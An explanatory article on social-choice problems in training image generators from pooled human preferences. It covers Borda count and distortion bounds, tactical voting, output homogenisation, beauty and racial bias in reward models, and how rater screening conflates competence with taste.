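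Sometimes the guess doesn't matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count gives the same order as average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. (The proof also requires small departures to be possible, which ordinary bell curves satisfy.) Roughly, people must disagree to the same degree about every image. In the cat example at the start, two competent pictures in similar styles might come close to this, but a bold photograph and an inoffensive compromise don't, because people disagree much more about the photograph.

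Ranking by Borda count can differ from ranking by average value even when a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. In another example from the same paper, option A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Option B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the remaining 10%, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the option with the higher average in each pair. Yet B beats A on Borda count, by 0.60 to 0.57, because Borda count doesn't reflect how much more A is worth to the people who like it.

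This isn't necessarily bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous, even though it could also help a minority with a serious need. Using average utility is also a choice about how to treat people, and it requires us to compare one person's enjoyment with another's.

A developer who wants the output with the highest average score can't always identify it from anonymous pairwise votes. Suppose half of people would gain 3 points from seeing B instead of A, and half would lose 1. B is then better by 1 point on average. If instead half would gain 1 and half would lose 3, A is better by 1 point on average. People split 50–50 between A and B in both cases, so collecting more votes wouldn't help the developer tell them apart.

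Numerical ratings would help if raters used the scale in the same way. Another option is to record when two votes come from the same person. With the 73% preference from earlier, raters who all wavered equally would repeat their answer only about 61% of the time, while raters with fixed tastes would always repeat it. Shirali and colleagues use such linked judgements to estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct the training. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes timing anonymous raters instead. In its model of decision-making, people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can be used to recover the average preference. However, a distracted rater could presumably answer slowly and look undecided.

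### How bad can the result be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. For a given population, they calculate

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model's outputs

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all populations. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best average. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case, people get half of what they could have had.

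If raters always choose what they prefer, Borda count has unlimited distortion. If G is worth 0.01 to everybody and X is worth 0.005, the rankings stay the same and G still wins, although F is worth 60 times as much on average. We could make the ratio as large as we like by making G worth less.

Gölz and colleagues instead assume that raters sometimes choose the output they like less. Each person gives every output a value u between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))). β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, and is the same for everyone. Someone who barely prefers G to X will choose between them almost at random, so the votes contain some information about how strongly people feel. If β is about 4.6, a person picks a worthless image over a perfect one 1% of the time. With that much noise, F scores about 2.2 in the example and G, the useless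 compromise, loses with only 1.0.

But votes still understate strong preferences. At this value of β, a preference of size 1 raises the chance that a person picks the option they prefer from 50% to 99%, or by 49 points. A preference of size 0.01 raises it by about 1.15 points. So a preference 100 times as strong has only about 43 times the effect. A large group who hardly care can therefore cancel out a small group who care a lot, even if the small group's preferences add up to more than twice as much.

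Gölz and colleagues use such a population to prove that some loss is unavoidable. A small minority loves one output and gets nothing from the others, while the majority gets a tiny benefit from every output except that one. They balance the groups so that every pair splits 50–50. A method that receives one comparison from each person can't tell which output the minority loves. When there are many outputs, it can't guarantee a distortion below

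D = (β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6.

The table compares this limit with their results for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Nash learning from human feedback. The first column of results is for training that can move any distance from the starting model, and the second is for training that must stay within a fixed distance of it.

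| Method | Distortion if training can move freely | Distortion if the model must stay close |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee, one vote per person | D | D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |

With β at 4.6, D² is about 5.5. If training could change the model freely, RLHF and DPO would achieve at least 18% of the best possible average, compared with at least 43% for Nash learning. These minimums are for the worst population, and most populations could do much better.

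Nash learning looks for a mix of outputs that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix, rather than scoring each output individually. If one output beats all the others by majority, as F does, it chooses that one. The method has the best guarantee of the three, but it isn't always right. With perfectly consistent raters, it would choose F even if G were worth 0.9 to everyone. Its guarantee also concerns the average across all users, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to particular groups.

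RLHF can do much worse when the model must stay close to its starting point, because the comparisons may have little to do with the images it can produce. Suppose that most votes compare either a photograph or a drawing with a third style. Training fits the scores mainly to those votes, and may rank the photograph and the drawing in the wrong order. If the model rarely produces the third style, and can't change enough to start producing it, it has to choose between the photograph and the drawing, whose relative scores are the least reliable.

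Developers do use votes on other models' pictures, as Ban and colleagues did. The theorem shows that such a mismatch can be very harmful, but doesn't establish whether it was harmful there. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. They also show that its distortion has no upper limit if the two outputs in a pair aren't chosen independently. People who build real datasets often choose pairs deliberately, for instance by matching high-scoring outputs with low-scoring ones.

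All of these results assume unlimited votes and a model that can learn exactly the right outputs for each prompt separately. An experiment by Shirali and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the problem might be outside the worst case. It used real chatbot conversations and three simulated groups of raters, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous votes agreed with the groups' average preference in 89.6% of test cases. Keeping only judgements on which all three groups agreed raised the figure to 93.9%. The loss is noticeable but not severe, although tastes in pictures may divide people less neatly than length does.

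### Voting tactically

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that training on pooled ratings inherits a weakness of Borda count that people who study elections have long known about. A rater who understands the method may be able to get a better result by lying about their preferences.

In the example, G wins if everyone votes honestly. But fans of the bold photograph, F, can change the result by claiming to prefer the dull image to G whenever they see that pair. Each percentage point of raters who do this lowers G's total by 0.01. G starts 0.2 ahead, so F wins once slightly more than 20% of all raters, or a third of F's fans, vote this way.

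The fans of the line drawing could respond by voting for X, the dull image, over every other image, because they like it more than F. If both groups vote tactically, X gets 2.4 points, F 1.8, G 1.0 and M 0.8. The reward model then gives its highest score to X, even though every rater considers it worse than G.

To vote tactically, raters need to know roughly which images are in the comparison and how others will vote, and they need to care about the result. A contractor paid by the hour to judge a few hundred pairs may have no reason to do it, but someone with a stake in a public ranking might. None of this evidence shows how often raters vote tactically.

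*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two methods by other researchers for learning from raters with different preferences. Both account for these differences, but a rater can still sometimes gain by misreporting, so neither method is strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

Random dictatorship, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats as its main example, does remove it. The rule picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Lying can't help, since a rater's answers matter only when that rater is picked. In the fashion example, people would see F 60% of the time and M 40% of the time. The average value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is lower than the 0.6 from always showing F, but the minority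 sometimes gets its favourite.

### Why a single score leads to a single style

Random dictatorship also takes advantage of an image generator's ability to return a different picture each time, whereas an election usually has to fill one seat. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a model that always produces the Borda winner can't reflect a lack of consensus, and proposes giving each group's preferred output a share of the probability instead.

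Training on a single score has the opposite effect. With the scores calculated above, a generator that produces F 60% of the time and M 40% of the time averages about 0.06, while one that always produces G averages 0.54. The average doesn't reward variety, so the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring image every time.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts this. It is normally based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training then maximises

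average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative of this expression to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is

new probability of A ∝ starting probability of A × exp(r(A) / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Every image keeps some of its original probability, but the advantage of a higher score grows exponentially. Suppose the starting model produces our four images equally often. The table shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker.

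| Image | Start | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, glossy compromise | 25% | 39% | 74% | 99% |
| F, bold photograph | 25% | 31% | 25% | 1% |
| M, line drawing | 25% | 17% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| X, dull image | 25% | 13% | under 1% | under 0.1% |

G leads F by only 0.22 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes, but with a weak penalty G gets almost all of the probability. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes, a small error in combining people's preferences can therefore have a large effect on the outputs.

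Researchers have drawn different conclusions about whether the penalty prevents this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) says it does, because every output that was possible at the start remains possible. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) says a fixed penalty can fail, because a large enough gap in reward pushes the best option's share as close to 100% as you like. Both theorems are correct. In the last column of the table, the line drawing's probability is still above zero but well under one in a million, so someone who wants a line drawing will almost never get one.

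Without any penalty, a model may lose variety even when several options score equally. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, two common reinforcement-learning methods eventually settle on a single option, even if several are good. An option that happens to come up more often early in training gets more reinforcement, which makes it come up still more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same narrowing when options are nearly equal, across several areas of reinforcement learning. Most of this research is about language models and other systems rather than image generators, but the mathematics of maximising an average score is the same.

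Scoring images one at a time also leaves out the value of offering a choice. If users see two pictures per prompt, showing F and M gives everyone their favourite, which is better than showing two copies of G whenever u is below 1. But the scores of F and M average zero, while those of two copies of G average 0.54. To make the generator offer both styles, the developer has to reward the variety of the set as well as the score of each picture, as Krea's developers did when they trained their prompt rewriter.

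## What does pooled training do to the outputs?

A generator trained toward one kind of high-scoring picture may keep producing it even when the user asks for something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, tested this by asking for bad pictures. They had in mind artists who break the usual rules on purpose, for example with a blurred photograph or a grim anti-war image.

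They began with 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For each caption they picked two to four qualities, such as lighting, colour or emotion, and looked up how an existing guide for image raters describes a bad result for each quality. A language model then rewrote the caption to request those faults, so a prompt for a pizza might become a prompt for a blurry, noisy, flat pizza.

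Ten generators each made one image from the ordinary caption and one from the rewritten caption. A large vision-language model judged which image better matched the rewritten caption. The generator succeeded only if the judge picked the image made from that caption, so a tie counted as a failure. This is a low bar, since a slight blur could be enough. Eighteen people checked a sample of 40 cases, and the judge agreed with them 85% of the time.

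The table also gives average scores from HPSv3, a reward model built to predict general human preference. HPSv3 scored both images against the ordinary caption, so a big drop means the generator did make a worse-looking picture when prompted to.

| Generator | Tuning | Success | HPSv3, ordinary image | HPSv3, flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | probably already tuned for looks | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
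| DanceFlux | Flux Dev, tuned mainly on a preference score | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Flux Dev, tuned on complex prompts | 60% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | a rawer Flux model, tuned to Krea's taste | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | base model | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | SDXL family, tuned for looks | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | base model | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
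| 3.5 Medium + GenEval | tuned on prompt following | 72% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| 3.5 Medium + PickScore | tuned on a preference score | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Google's closed model | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux failed in 64% of cases, compared with 44% for its base model. Playground also did clearly worse than SDXL. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore hardly changed its success rate, but made its flawed images much more polished (10.7, up from 6.5). The tuned model still moved in the direction the prompt asked for, but not nearly as far as the untuned one.

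The most useful comparison is between the two tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which started from the same model and went through the same kind of reinforcement learning. One was rewarded for getting the requested objects and their arrangement right, and its flawed images scored almost the same as the base model's. The other was rewarded for predicted human preference, and its flawed images scored four points higher. So the polish came from the preference score rather than from reinforcement learning in general, unless one version had much more training than the other.

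Nano Banana's ordinary images scored about as high as Flux Dev's, yet it followed the rewritten prompt almost every time. A model can therefore produce polished images by default and still follow prompts that ask for something else. Models that don't follow such prompts may still have some ability to produce flawed images. Guo and colleagues could often elicit them with negative guidance, which steers a generator away from listed qualities, though it needed careful adjustment.

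To make the task easier, they also gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea one of Nano Banana's flawed images along with the flawed prompt. Both models cleaned up the image, and its HPSv3 score rose by 3.1 points with DanceFlux and 2.2 with Flux Krea.

### When the reward model overrides the prompt

Guo and colleagues tested the reward models in a similar way. Each model scored both images against the rewritten prompt, and was correct if it gave the higher score to the image that the judge thought was the better match. The researchers also tested CLIP and BLIP, which several of the reward models are built on. These two were trained to match images with captions, but not on human preferences.

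| Scorer | Trained on preferences? | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% | 0.89 |
| CLIP | No | 91% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% | 0.71 |
| HPS | Yes | 84% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% | 0.71 |
| MPS | Yes | 71% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% | 0.39 |

Accuracy is a little misleading here because the flawed image was usually the right answer, so a scorer that favoured flawed images would do well regardless of the prompt. AUROC corrects for this. It is the probability that a scorer favours the flawed image more strongly in a pair where that image is right than in a pair where it is wrong, and guessing would give 0.5. All six preference-trained models still score below CLIP and BLIP. This suggests that the prompts weren't too complicated for a small model, and that preference training made it worse at following them.

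*Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, reports a similar result for emotions. The researchers generated happy images and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, aiming to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy version higher 81% of the time, while BLIP got 96% of the same cases right. DanceFlux could make happy faces on request, but usually produced neutral or happy ones when the prompt asked for a negative emotion.

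They also scored real paintings, using a plain description of each picture as the prompt. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while polished AI images typically score between 10 and 15. Three less famous works got negative scores. Across roughly 10,000 paintings, some reward models scored the paintings lower on average than the output of very early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

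The paintings' scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because reward scores are only comparable between pictures made for the same prompt. A fairer test would compare *The Scream* with a glossy AI picture made from the same description. The tests with rewritten captions and edited emotions don't have this problem.

### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) traced a single preference from raters to finished images. They had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though two in each set were photographs of celebrities. They asked some participants to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

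The main analysis used only the two photographs in each set, since neither could contain generation errors. Under both instructions, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). However, people rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

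A simulated leaderboard gives some idea of the size of the effect, which the p-values don't measure. Public leaderboards often use Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a contest between less attractive photographs (average rating 34) and more attractive AI faces (68). The AI faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive (64 against 54), they led by only 12 points, which corresponds to winning about 52%.

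The instructions made little difference. The AI faces led by 131 points with the aesthetic wording, winning about 68% of comparisons, and by 117 points with the fidelity wording, winning about 66%. Rewording the question is therefore unlikely to remove the bias. The researchers chose these match-ups to bring out the effect, so the figures show what could happen on a leaderboard rather than how distorted any real one is.

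In one test of reward models, software altered 100 celebrity portraits by changing one of 40 features at a time, such as hair colour or nose shape. For four of the five preference models, the score correlated most closely with the strength of the "attractive" feature, at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. ImageReward had the weakest correlation, at 0.30. The instructions to its raters had stressed fidelity and a match with the text, but those raters also described and scored each image before ranking, which may have made them look more slowly and carefully.

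CLIP and LAION's aesthetic predictor did not show this pattern. Mannering and colleagues treat both as controls without preference training, but CLIP is the better control because LAION's predictor also learned from people's ratings.

Editing a face to make it more attractive can change other things too, so the researchers also looked at unedited photographs. In two collections of real faces, HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35, which means attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. That share is modest, but attractiveness can still outweigh obvious defects. Four reward models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022) higher than an unattractive one from GPT-Image-2 (2026), even though the older model's face had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth.

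Finally, the researchers used HPSv2.1 to guide generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and another's rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

The guidance changed more than attractiveness. In a run of 300 images, a classifier found that 61 faces went from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier had labelled every face white from the start, so this run couldn't show a shift toward white faces. In a second experiment, a different generator often produced a white face where it had produced a non-white one before fine-tuning on PickScore. A classifier judged apparent race here, which isn't quite the same as measuring skin tone.

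Mannering and colleagues removed much of the bias afterwards by subtracting a multiple of predicted attractiveness from each score. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. The raters' choices still contain the bias, and the correction works only for a preference that someone has already identified and can measure.

Generators that people actually use also tend to make attractive faces. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) prompted generators for people such as doctors and cooks without mentioning looks. They had 550 Americans rate a sample of the results from 1 to 7. Faces from each of the 23 generators in the comparison got higher average ratings than photographs of real people, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points.

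Alvero and colleagues used three automated measures to compare faces of different racial groups from 27 generators. Faces from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people scored lowest on all three. The measures might be biased toward white faces, but on one of them the gap between white and Black faces was 0.61 standard deviations for generated images and 0.23 for photographs. If a constant bias in the measure were the only cause, the two gaps would be the same.

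### Demographic groups or natural-looking photographs?

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examines demographic bias in the reward models. It compares pictures that differ in a person's apparent race or gender but are otherwise as similar as possible. HPS and ImageReward generally gave the highest scores to pictures of white people, and optimising images with these two models tended to turn people of other races into white people. Optimising with PickScore raised the rate of sexual or otherwise unsafe images by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects.

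*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Xu made six copies of each of 210 photographs of real faces, changing only the skin, which was slightly lighter or darker in each copy. Four scorers then rated the originals and the copies. A scorer that favoured light skin would give higher scores as the skin got lighter. But the scores from LAION's predictor and PickScore fell whether the skin was made lighter or darker, and the original photograph scored highest or close to it.

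To test whether skin was a factor, Xu made the same change to everything in the photograph except the skin. The scores of these two models fell by about as much. Xu concludes that the models penalise departures from the original photograph. They do not receive the original as input, so they are presumably responding to signs that a picture looks unnatural.

The label doesn't fit all four scorers. The effect was weak for ImageReward, and the changes barely affected HPSv2's scores. PickScore gave lower scores to photographs with altered lightness or colour, but higher scores to strongly blurred ones.

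Xu also ran the test on 54 AI-generated faces, and there LAION's predictor seemed to favour darker skin. Picking the highest-scoring of four copies shifted the skin tone by 26 degrees on a scale that dermatologists use, or about one skin type out of six. With real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees, too small to distinguish from chance. Audits that rely on generated faces may therefore be misleading, because a generator may change the lighting or the rendering along with the skin.

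Even so, both audits can be right. A scorer might take two points off every photograph of a Black person. Xu compares each photograph only with altered copies of itself, so the deduction would cancel out. *Bias at the End of the Score* compares pictures of different people, so it could detect the deduction. Apparent race also involves hair and the shape of the face, which Xu's edits don't change. And choosing among four copies of one photograph can't turn one person into another, whereas optimising a generated image can.

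Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute the findings about racial groups. They do show that two scorers don't simply reward lighter skin, a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

### Is averaging to blame?

Guo and colleagues object to training on the average preference of an imaginary person, partly because it overrides what the actual user wants. But a uniform look in the outputs could have at least four causes: the reward model might average away differences in taste, each rater might favour what is familiar, developers might optimise too hard toward a preference score, or the training images might have been too similar to begin with. For image generators, the experiments give the most support to hard optimisation and very little to averaging itself.

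None of Guo's experiments varied whose votes, or how many people's votes, a reward model learned from. HPSv3, which did worst, isn't even a raw pool, because its developers screened the raters. PickScore learned from people who simply clicked on the image they personally preferred, and it was the most accurate of the preference models. If unfiltered pooling were the main problem, we'd expect something closer to the reverse. (The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that pooling is harmless.)

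Guo's prompts also asked for faults that most people would dislike in an ordinary picture. A reward model trained on one person's votes could fail in the same way. People rarely ask for a blurry pizza, so the model can judge most training pairs correctly by favoring the sharper image, and few pairs train it to do otherwise.

Individuals also tend to prefer attractive faces before their votes are combined, which Mannering and colleagues found by first averaging the results within each participant. People agree more about faces than about any other kind of image, so there is less disagreement to average away.

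Averaging can still make the outputs more alike. A generator tuned to one person's votes would produce more of the faces that person likes, including some that few others would choose. When votes are pooled, these individual preferences largely cancel out, and the generator favors the preferences raters share. Different users then get similar faces.

To measure this, a researcher would need votes that record who cast them. They could train one reward model on everyone's votes and others on the votes of people with similar tastes, then tune a copy of the same generator equally hard with each. None of these studies did that. The closest case is Flux Krea, which was tuned to a single team's taste and followed more of Guo's prompts than any other Flux model. But it also started from a rawer model, and Guo and colleagues think lighter tuning may explain the result just as well.

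### Familiarity

The evidence on familiarity comes mostly from text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which raters tended to favour answers that were more probable under an untuned language model, even when the alternatives were equally correct. The study calls this typicality bias. A reward model that predicted these raters' choices perfectly would still reward conventional writing, and collecting more votes wouldn't change that.

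We can see what this does by adding it to the formula for training with a KL penalty. Suppose that raters' scores have two parts:

r(A) = quality of A + a × log(starting probability of A)

where a is the strength of the preference for the familiar. Then training gives

new probability of A ∝ (starting probability of A)^(1 + a/λ) × exp(quality of A / λ)

Suppose two pictures of the cat are equally good, and the starting model produces one, a photograph, 60% of the time and the other, a gouache, 40% of the time. If a is 0, the split stays at 60–40 however weak the penalty is. If a is 0.2, the photograph's share rises to 69% when λ is 0.2, and to 88% when λ is 0.05. Optimising hard enough turns a slight preference that all the raters share into a strong one in the outputs. Averaging plays no part here, because the raters all agree.

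It's less clear whether this happens with pictures. Mannering and colleagues asked participants how familiar each face seemed, and more familiar faces weren't significantly more likely to rank higher. But the study was small, and a face can look typical without reminding you of anyone.

Tuning may hide variety without destroying it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalised sampling, in which the user asks a language model for several answers and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked for five jokes about coffee can offer some that it would rarely tell if asked for only one.

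### Optimisation and training data

Mannering and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about optimisation. They guided their generators with a method called ReNO, which adjusts only the random noise from which a generator builds each picture, so the training data and the network stay the same. As the number of optimisation steps increased, the faces became more attractive, whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face. Filtered training data can't explain that change, though it may explain why the generator could produce such faces.

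Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces the variety of language models' outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that imitating example answers preserved variety and that direct preference optimisation then reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that in some model families the largest loss comes earlier, during imitation. It also reports that models can end up more varied than the human writing they should match.

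Training data can make outputs more alike even without any votes from raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data its developers used after the initial training. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports that CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures rather than preferences, generally ranks photographs of Black people last. Some of the racial bias in reward models built on CLIP may therefore have existed before any rater voted.

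Comparing successive versions of commercial generators doesn't isolate the effect of pooled training. Between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, the gap in attractiveness between generated faces and photographs grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in human ratings but shrank on the automated measures. As Alvero and colleagues point out, a new release can change the training data, preference tuning, filtering and architecture all at once.

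## Can raters be screened for competence without being screened for taste?

In the cat example, a competence filter removed 20 raters who always clicked on the left-hand image, and few people would object to that. But many filters compare a rater's choices with someone else's, and a rater whose choices match poorly may be careless or may just like different pictures.

### How developers check raters

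The simplest tool is an attention check, such as an instruction midway through a batch to click on the right-hand image regardless of what it shows. Developers may also reject answers that arrive too fast. Neither check depends on what the rater likes, but a worker can get around a minimum time by waiting.

A test question has an answer that the developer already knows. If the prompt asks for three cats and only one of the two images shows three, that image is the right choice. Developers can use such questions as an entrance test or mix them into ordinary work. They can also use pairs of images for which the "known" answer is the favourite of a panel of artists, but then the question tests whether the rater shares the panel's taste as well as whether the rater looked.

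A developer can screen raters with an agreement threshold, which doesn't require correct answers in advance. Several raters judge the same pairs, and the developer drops anyone who disagrees with the others too often. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that OpenAI generally gave 5% of its tasks to ten labellers each and looked at how well their rankings agreed.

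### The case for weighting accurate raters

When a question has a correct answer, there is a good mathematical argument for caring about accuracy. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often the majority of a jury is right. Suppose that n raters (an odd number, to avoid ties) each pick the correct image from a pair with probability p, and that one rater's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. Then

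P(majority is right) = sum over all k > n/2 of [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if raters judge independently and each has a probability p above 1/2 of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. With p at 0.6, the majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below 1/2, the probability falls toward 0 as the group grows. With p at 0.4, the majority of 101 raters is right about 2% of the time.

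If some raters are more accurate than others, a plain majority wastes information. When a rater of accuracy p votes for an image, that vote is p / (1 − p) times as likely if the image is the correct one as if it isn't. Because the errors are independent, we can multiply these ratios together for all the raters, or add up their logarithms. So the best rule gives each rater the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

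and picks the image with the higher total. (This assumes that each image is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and that a rater is equally accurate whichever it is.) A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2. A rater who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so each of their votes counts against the image they chose.

Someone still has to estimate p. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to do this when nobody knows the correct answers. In outline, it starts with the majority's answer to each question and estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they match those answers. It then weights the votes by accuracy, revises the answers, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Many later methods for cleaning crowdsourced data follow the same pattern.

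*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, gives figures we can compare with Condorcet's theorem. On a set of comparisons, individual labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the theorem would predict 81% for the majority. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time in another part of the data. If we assume that they also made random errors, the prediction falls to about 78%, close to the observed 77%.

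For summaries, then, the assumption of one correct answer and independent errors is roughly right. But summaries are a favourable case, because they can get a fact wrong or miss the main point.

### What goes wrong when there is no correct answer

Suppose a developer asks a reference panel to pick its favourite image from each of several hundred pairs that differ only in style. New raters must agree with the panel at least 80% of the time.

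Rater A judges carefully but has unusual taste. When she sees a pair again, she makes the same choice 95% of the time. She agrees with the panel on only 70% of pairs, though, so she fails a screen based on agreement with it.

Rater B shares the panel's taste but picks the wrong image at random on 15% of pairs. He agrees with the panel 85% of the time and passes. When he sees the same pair twice, he repeats his choice only if he picks his favourite both times or the wrong image both times, so his consistency is 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%.

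The 80% gate therefore admits B, the less reliable judge, and rejects A, the more reliable one. Weighting by accuracy also favours B, because A's weight is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 and B's is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. If two raters like A both disagree with B, B outvotes them by 1.73 to 1.69.

The formula is fine, but it needs the probability that a rater is right, and the developer has used agreement with the panel instead. When raters are counting cats, these are nearly the same. When they are judging style, agreement depends on how careful the rater is and how closely their taste resembles the panel's, and one percentage can't separate the two. The errors aren't independent either, since people who share A's taste will all disagree with the panel on the same pairs.

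The Dawid-Skene method doesn't need a panel, but it treats the majority as the panel. Suppose that six out of ten raters always prefer photographs to gouaches, and the other four always prefer the gouaches. The method starts by taking the majority's choice, the photograph, as the right answer every time. In the simplest version, which gives each rater a single accuracy, it then estimates that the six are always right and the four are always wrong. The four therefore get negative weights, and their votes for a gouache count as evidence for the photograph. The method ends up giving the photograph a probability of 100%, even though the raters split 60–40.

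### Three real screens

HPSv3, the reward model that did worst on requests for flawed images, learned partly from screened raters. As Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, describe it, 20 professional artists first judged 600 pairs, with a reported convergence of 80%. New raters then had to give the right answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs picked at random from this set. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair in the main dataset, and the team trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. (Ma and colleagues also mention a 90% threshold for agreement.)

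They wanted more reliable data because they thought a lack of standard annotation practices had biased earlier datasets. They also write that preference is subjective, so they impose "no fixed acceptance standard", which is hard to reconcile with an entrance test that has right answers.

With only 20 questions, luck affects who passes. If the artists were the panel in the example, rater A would pass about 24% of the time and rater B about 83%. Someone clicking at random would pass 0.6% of the time, so the test keeps out almost everyone who doesn't look at the pictures.

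It might also keep out some of the artists. If 80% convergence means that the average artist matched the panel's answer on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail the test about 37% of the time. (If it means that any two artists agreed on 80% of pairs, the failure rate would be lower.)

The confidence threshold may matter more than the test. In one example in *HPSv3*, eight of nine raters agreed and the confidence score was 0.98. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs on which at least eight of nine raters agree. If 95% of people prefer one image, perhaps because the cat in the other has five legs, the pair has a 93% chance of being kept. If people split 60–40 over style, the chance is 7%.

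The few stylistic pairs that survive are also misleading. The more popular image wins in 95% of them, because the filter keeps only pairs with lopsided votes. A reward model trained on one winner per pair would learn a gap of about 2.9 points between the two styles, when the real 60–40 split implies 0.4. Some of this exaggeration comes from recording only the majority's choice, which would turn 60–40 into 73–27 even without the filter.

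Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to both parts of the screening because each discards disagreement, which is how unconventional preferences would show up. They also note that nearly 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues present the raters' ages as an advantage, partly because younger people know current fashions. They write that the ratings capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers", which is a reason to select for taste rather than competence.

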